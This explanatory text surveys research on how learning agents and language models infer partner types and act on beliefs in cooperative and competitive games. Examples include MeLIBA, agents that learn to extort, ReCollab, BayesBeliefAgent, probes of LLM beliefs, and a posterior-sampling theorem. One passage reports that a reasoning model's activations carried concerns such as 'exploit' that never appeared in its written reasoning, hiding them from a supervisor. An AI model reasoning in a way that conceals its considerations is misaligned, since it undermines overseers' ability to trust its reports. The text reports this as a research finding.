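Most of the calculations so far start from a list of types and a formula for how each type acts. RecBayes replaced the formula with a neural network but kept a list of known teams. A network that plays with enough partners in training can also learn to do without the list. It can learn to turn a history into a belief and a belief into an action, without anyone applying Bayes' rule to types.

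Suppose a network is trained on the sharing game, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable partners, to predict whether a partner will honour the next stake. After one honoured stake, the best prediction is a 79% chance, the same as Bayes' rule gives. The network can learn this from examples alone, without being given the rates at which reliable and unreliable partners honour stakes (95% and 40%).

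### A belief learned from many partners

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents a system of this kind called MeLIBA. One network, the encoder, reads the history and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a short hidden vector. These means and variances describe a bell-shaped belief about the partner. A second network, the decoder, predicts the partner's future actions from the vector. A third, the policy, chooses the agent's own actions from the current state and the means and variances.

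The hidden vector has two parts. The lasting part $m$ describes what stays the same throughout a game, such as which colour of coin the partner prefers to collect. The temporary part $m_t$ describes what can change at every step, such as how many times in a row the agent has just cooperated. In simplified form, the encoder and decoder learn by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\text{future actions}\mid m,m_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}),$$

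where $q_t$ is the belief after step $t$. The first term rewards beliefs that predict the partner well. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous belief, and it discourages changes that don't improve the predictions.

Because the policy receives the variances, it can learn to act differently when the belief is uncertain, for instance by testing the partner. (GSCU, the system that switched between a greedy and a conservative policy, also summarises opponents as vectors.)

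The first test was 13 rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, each loses 1. The agent's partner was one of three types, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The best plan is to swerve until the partner does, which reveals its type, and then to go straight whenever it is about to swerve again. With the type that needs only one swerve, this earns 8 every second round.

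MeLIBA learned this plan. The lasting part of its vector distinguished the three partners within a step or two, and the temporary part tracked the number of swerves. A version without the temporary part did worse, and an earlier method, LIOM, did worse still. LIOM's policy received one random draw from the belief instead of the means and variances, so it had no information about how uncertain the belief was. The random draws may also have hurt performance more than usual because the vector was so small.

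In a second game, two agents collected coloured coins and took them to matching banks. Two of the three possible partners sought only one colour and the third alternated, so the agent's best strategy was to infer its partner's preference and collect the other coins. MeLIBA scored about 10, compared with 7.7 for a network given the same history but not trained to predict its partner, and 1.3 for a fixed policy chosen to do well on average. LIOM did as well as MeLIBA here, so the advantage of using the whole belief depends on the task.

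In both games, MeLIBA played with the same three partners at test time as in training. The encoder would also produce a mean and a variance for a fourth kind of partner, but nothing in its training would make those estimates accurate.

### Adaptation that a partner can exploit

MeLIBA's networks don't change during a game. They adapt only because the history they receive keeps growing, which researchers call *in-context* learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ability lets a partner take advantage of an agent, but can also lead two agents to cooperate.

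The researchers trained small networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each agent played half of its training games with another learning agent and half with fixed partners. Each fixed partner was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from play which kind of partner they had.

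Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. In the other, a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of each action after history $h$, and plays with probabilities

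$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta Q(h,a)},$$

where $p$ is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values count. The network then trains again on the resulting games.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up in mutual defection if they trained without the fixed partners, or if the researchers told them at the start of each game who they were playing.

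Three further experiments suggest why it helped not to know the partner's type. The researchers first trained an agent only with fixed partners, and it learned to find a good response to each within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to *extort* the first, rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains.

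Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates, and never after the agent defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff in the current round by 1 but raises its expected payoff in the next round by $0.6\times2=1.2$, so in a long game the agent does best by always cooperating. It then earns 0.2 per round and the extorter earns 1.4, whereas each would earn 1 if both always cooperated. In the experiments, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round with the prediction method and about 1.25 with A2C.

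In the third experiment, two extorters played each other. Each one's play rewarded the other for cooperating more, and further training strengthened this effect until both cooperated. The A2C agents were less stable, and some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. This account also fits the earlier failures, because an agent that never has to infer its partner's type doesn't learn to adapt during a game, so its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it.

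Cooperation arose here because both sides kept training. An agent that has finished training and then meets an extorter is in the same position as the frozen agent. The loss limits from earlier sections wouldn't protect it, because 0.2 per round is more than its safety value of 0. To get a fairer share, it would have to refuse an offer that is better than nothing, which an agent that only plays best responses never does. The researchers expect similar dynamics in language models, but they tested only small networks in this one game.

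### One label or a running estimate

A language model can classify a partner from a description of its behaviour, without any training on the task. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used GPT-5 in this way in Overcooked. Four of the five teammate types had learned from extra rewards to favour potting onions, fetching plates, serving soup or a mixture of these. The agent had five policies, each trained for one type.

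For the first 20 of 400 steps, the agent plays the policy for the default teammate. A program then summarises the teammate's behaviour in words, such as how long it stood near the plates. GPT-5 receives this summary, a description of each type's typical behaviour, and the five most similar examples from a set of recorded games. GPT-5 picks one type, and the agent follows the matching policy for the rest of the game.

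| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the true type | – / 188 | – / 272 | – / 188 |
| ReCollab | 92% / 121 | 77% / 182 | 96% / 146 |
| GPT-5 without recorded examples | 66% / 103 | 39% / 150 | 35% / 66 |
| PLASTIC | 81% / 119 | 69% / 201 | 58% / 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96% / 130 | 69% / 201 | 81% / 140 |
| Default policy throughout | – / 46 | – / 190 | – / 44 |

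Share of teammates identified correctly / average score, in three kitchen layouts.

GPT-5's performance depended mostly on the recorded examples. Without them, it did worse than PLASTIC, the older Bayesian system, in every layout. Even with them, it was not clearly better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used the same behavioural measurements. Several of the score differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

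Better identification didn't always lead to better play. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab correctly identified the most teammates but scored lower than an agent that never adapted. One likely reason is that a single label, like the most-likely-type rule, leaves out how unsure the model was. The agent also never revises its choice, so one mistake lasts for 380 steps. In Coordination Ring, the only layout where the researchers varied the observation period, accuracy and score both peaked at 20 steps, and longer observation didn't help. The researchers think that a pair who start out coordinating badly find it hard to stop.

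In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) kept a running estimate instead. Their BayesBeliefAgent tracks the skill the partner is currently using, such as chopping or washing, which is closer to MeLIBA's temporary traits than to a lasting type. An ordinary program updates the estimate with the product rule. How the partner performs each skill is unknown, so the program uses the action probabilities of the agent's own controller. A language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, receives the posterior and chooses the agent's next skill.

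The agent also uses the posterior to decide when to replan. If the posterior has assigned one skill a high probability for several updates, and the partner then does something improbable under that skill, the agent stops what it is doing and queries the language model for a new plan.

The researchers tested it in a more complicated version of Overcooked with 12 partners, divided into three groups by the jobs they preferred. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model agent that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way, and with TALENTS and GAMMA, two agents trained with reinforcement learning.

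| Layout and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | TALENTS | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 732 | 1,212 | 1,189 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 | 388 | 398 | 360 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 549 | 1,101 | 692 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 313 | 1,019 | 1,124 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 | 161 | 935 | 649 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 271 | 1,237 | 864 |

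Average reward, with GPT-4o for BayesBeliefAgent.

BayesBeliefAgent usually beat ProAgent, often by a wide margin, but at least one of the trained agents beat BayesBeliefAgent in four of these six settings. In a third layout, where neither player could finish a dish alone, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made little consistent difference.

In the open layout, BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's skill correctly 79% of the time and ProAgent 78%. But even when ProAgent's estimate was right, it chose or continued an unhelpful skill in 41% of decisions, for instance by doing the same job as its partner, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. Since their beliefs were almost equally accurate, BayesBeliefAgent's advantage came from acting on its beliefs sooner.

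Tests that removed parts of the system support the same conclusion. With the first group of partners in the open layout, the agent averaged 1,405 when it used the posterior only to decide when to replan, and 1,190 when it only showed the posterior to the language model. Rewards varied widely between games, with standard deviations above 400. Frequent replanning could achieve similar rewards. An agent that replanned every ten steps averaged 1,490, but it replanned 43 times per game, whereas BayesBeliefAgent needed only two replans.

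ReCollab and BayesBeliefAgent played with different partners and on different versions of the game, so their scores don't show which approach is better. Both also leave part of the inference to ordinary software, which leaves open how well a language model infers types by itself.

### From observation to belief to action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the internals of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played simple two-action games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word.

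The researchers compared two kinds of belief. A *stated* belief is the model's answer when asked, for example, how often its opponent will play each action. To find an *internal* belief, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it chose an action. They trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the hidden fact from those numbers. An internal belief in this sense is information that a simple formula can extract, whether or not the model uses it.

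Internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five tasks, all except guessing the secret word, for which the researchers had to build the probe differently. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the models just answered a question. But this training doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, because the same kind of formula, trained on the raw game record instead of the activations, stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type. It came close to the probe only when predicting how often the opponent played each action, which mostly requires counting.

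Accuracy fell when the model had to combine several steps. If the prompt gave the action frequencies of two possible types, probes on the larger models picked the right type more than 75% of the time. If each type had different frequencies in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy was below 65%. Accuracy stayed low or fell further when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would act.

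But choosing a good action didn't always require knowing the type. In a related test with only the payoffs, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than when the prompt stated the frequencies. The researchers suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions and the payoffs.

To check whether the models updated their beliefs correctly, Sobotka and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the odds between two types, $z$ and $z'$. They compared each change in it with the change that Bayes' rule requires after an action $a_t$,

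$$\log\pi_z(a_t)-\log\pi_{z'}(a_t),$$

where $\pi_z(a_t)$ is the probability that type $z$ gives to the action. The required change doesn't shrink as the game goes on, just as a broken promise in the sharing game always divides the odds of "reliable" by 12.

In the two-action games, Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later in the game. Across the models, the correlation between the actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than internal beliefs at the start, and also got worse. If an agent's updates shrank to half the correct size, a broken promise would divide the odds by only about 3.5, and the agent would take too long to stop trusting a partner that had changed.

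The opponent's actions in some rounds were also easier to recover from the models' activations than those in others. In Llama at round 15, the first and latest actions were the easiest to recover and the middle ones were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and cheating in between, though they didn't test such an opponent.

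The largest gap was between belief and action. In 1,000 two-action games with random payoffs, the researchers calculated what each model would have earned by best-responding to its own internal belief. This was more than the model actually earned in about 95% of games. That count includes tiny differences, since a model falls short if it gives even a small probability to the worse action. But the total shortfall was also large. Llama's play achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, while a best response to its internal belief would have achieved nearly all of it.

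The advantage remained when the researchers considered only each model's most likely action. Best-responding to the stated beliefs would also have helped. In these games, the models had enough information to play well and only still needed to compare two expected payoffs.

This is partly because the models favoured the letter A. They often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but gave much less to an equally good action labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favoured the action labelled A. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

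The researchers also altered the activations directly, pushing them towards a different belief. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it did no better than chance. So the information the probes found had only a small influence on the choice of action. The model may also rely on other information that a linear probe doesn't capture.

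The prompts for the two-action games asked for only a single letter, so these results mainly concern play without written reasoning. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in two-action games but reappeared in three-action games.

### Tit-for-tat mistaken for a defector

Written reasoning lets a model compare hypotheses before it acts. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason in text. The model played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 5 and the other player 0. In each round, the model was shown the last ten rounds and told that there was a 70% chance of another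 round.

The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, with 50 games for each. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked the model which of the five it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Best action before reasoning | Best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
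| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The last two columns give the average probability of the best action.

Reasoning helped in four of the five cases. It often did so without identifying the opponent, because defecting is the best response to a random player and the model tended to defect when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, the model should cooperate, but reasoning halved the probability that it did. Almost half of these rounds ended with the wrong opponent model. In 95% of those, the right one had been the most probable earlier in the reasoning.

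In one such round, the model's probability for tit-for-tat stayed close to one for more than a dozen sentences. The model then reconsidered one of its own earlier defections, and within ten sentences the probability fell almost to zero. Expressions of doubt also became less frequent as the games went on, whether or not the model's belief was correct.

However, not all of these wrong answers are failures of reasoning. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, a triggered grim strategy or constant defection. The model couldn't distinguish these strategies because it had kept defecting itself. As with the two cautious copiers in the previous section, it could only learn more by cooperating again.

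A test would often have been worthwhile. Suppose the model cooperates once after such a record, defects in the next round, and then cooperates permanently if the opponent cooperated in that round. Compared with defecting for the rest of the game, this lowers the model's total payoff by 1 against an opponent that always defects and raises it by about 3.6 on average against tit-for-tat. The test is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 22%, so a model that considered the three strategies equally likely should have tried it.

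The written reasoning was also incomplete. The researchers used a method that translates a model's activations into the words it is disposed to produce later. In 74% of rounds, this translation included words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the text. A partner or supervisor who read only the text could miss a concern that may have affected the model's choice.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested one model with 14 billion parameters against opponents that never learn. Their results don't show whether larger models give up correct beliefs in the same way.

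### When posterior sampling is enough

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that language-model agents can learn to play well without special training. Kang extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes that players always best-respond to their whole belief. Kang assumes instead that an agent draws one opponent strategy at random from its posterior and best-responds to that. In the sharing game, an agent using this shortcut made a bad full stake 70% of the time.

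The shortcut does less harm as the agent becomes more certain. If the agent gives probability $p_k$ to strategy $k$, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that it falls short of a best response to its belief by at most

$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^2.$$

This is the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies. It is 0.42 when the belief is split 70 to 30 and 0.02 when it is split 99 to 1. So if the posterior eventually concentrates on the true strategy, or on strategies equivalent to it for the agent's purposes, the loss from sampling disappears. Kang then shows that play between such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

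The proof assumes that the game never ends and that every player sees every action. It also assumes that each agent has a finite list of strategies that includes the one its opponent uses, and that play eventually reveals which one that is. The theorem excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where learning to predict an opponent conflicts with playing optimally. It doesn't give the number of rounds the agents need, and the equilibrium may be a bad one, since permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

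The experiments above may not meet two of these conditions. A model that has defected for ten rounds against tit-for-tat may never get the evidence it needs to identify its opponent. Kang also cites research in which language models behave roughly like Bayesian learners in stable, repetitive tasks. But the three models that Sobotka and colleagues studied drifted away from Bayes' rule within ten rounds and often failed to act on their inferences.

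Kang reports that agents built on Qwen 3.5-27B behaved as the theory predicts in five repeated games against copies of themselves. The language model only guessed the opponent's strategy from a short menu. A separate procedure then simulated several possible replies and picked the one with the highest payoff. The experiments therefore support combining a language model with explicit planning, but they don't show that the model would have used its beliefs well on its own.
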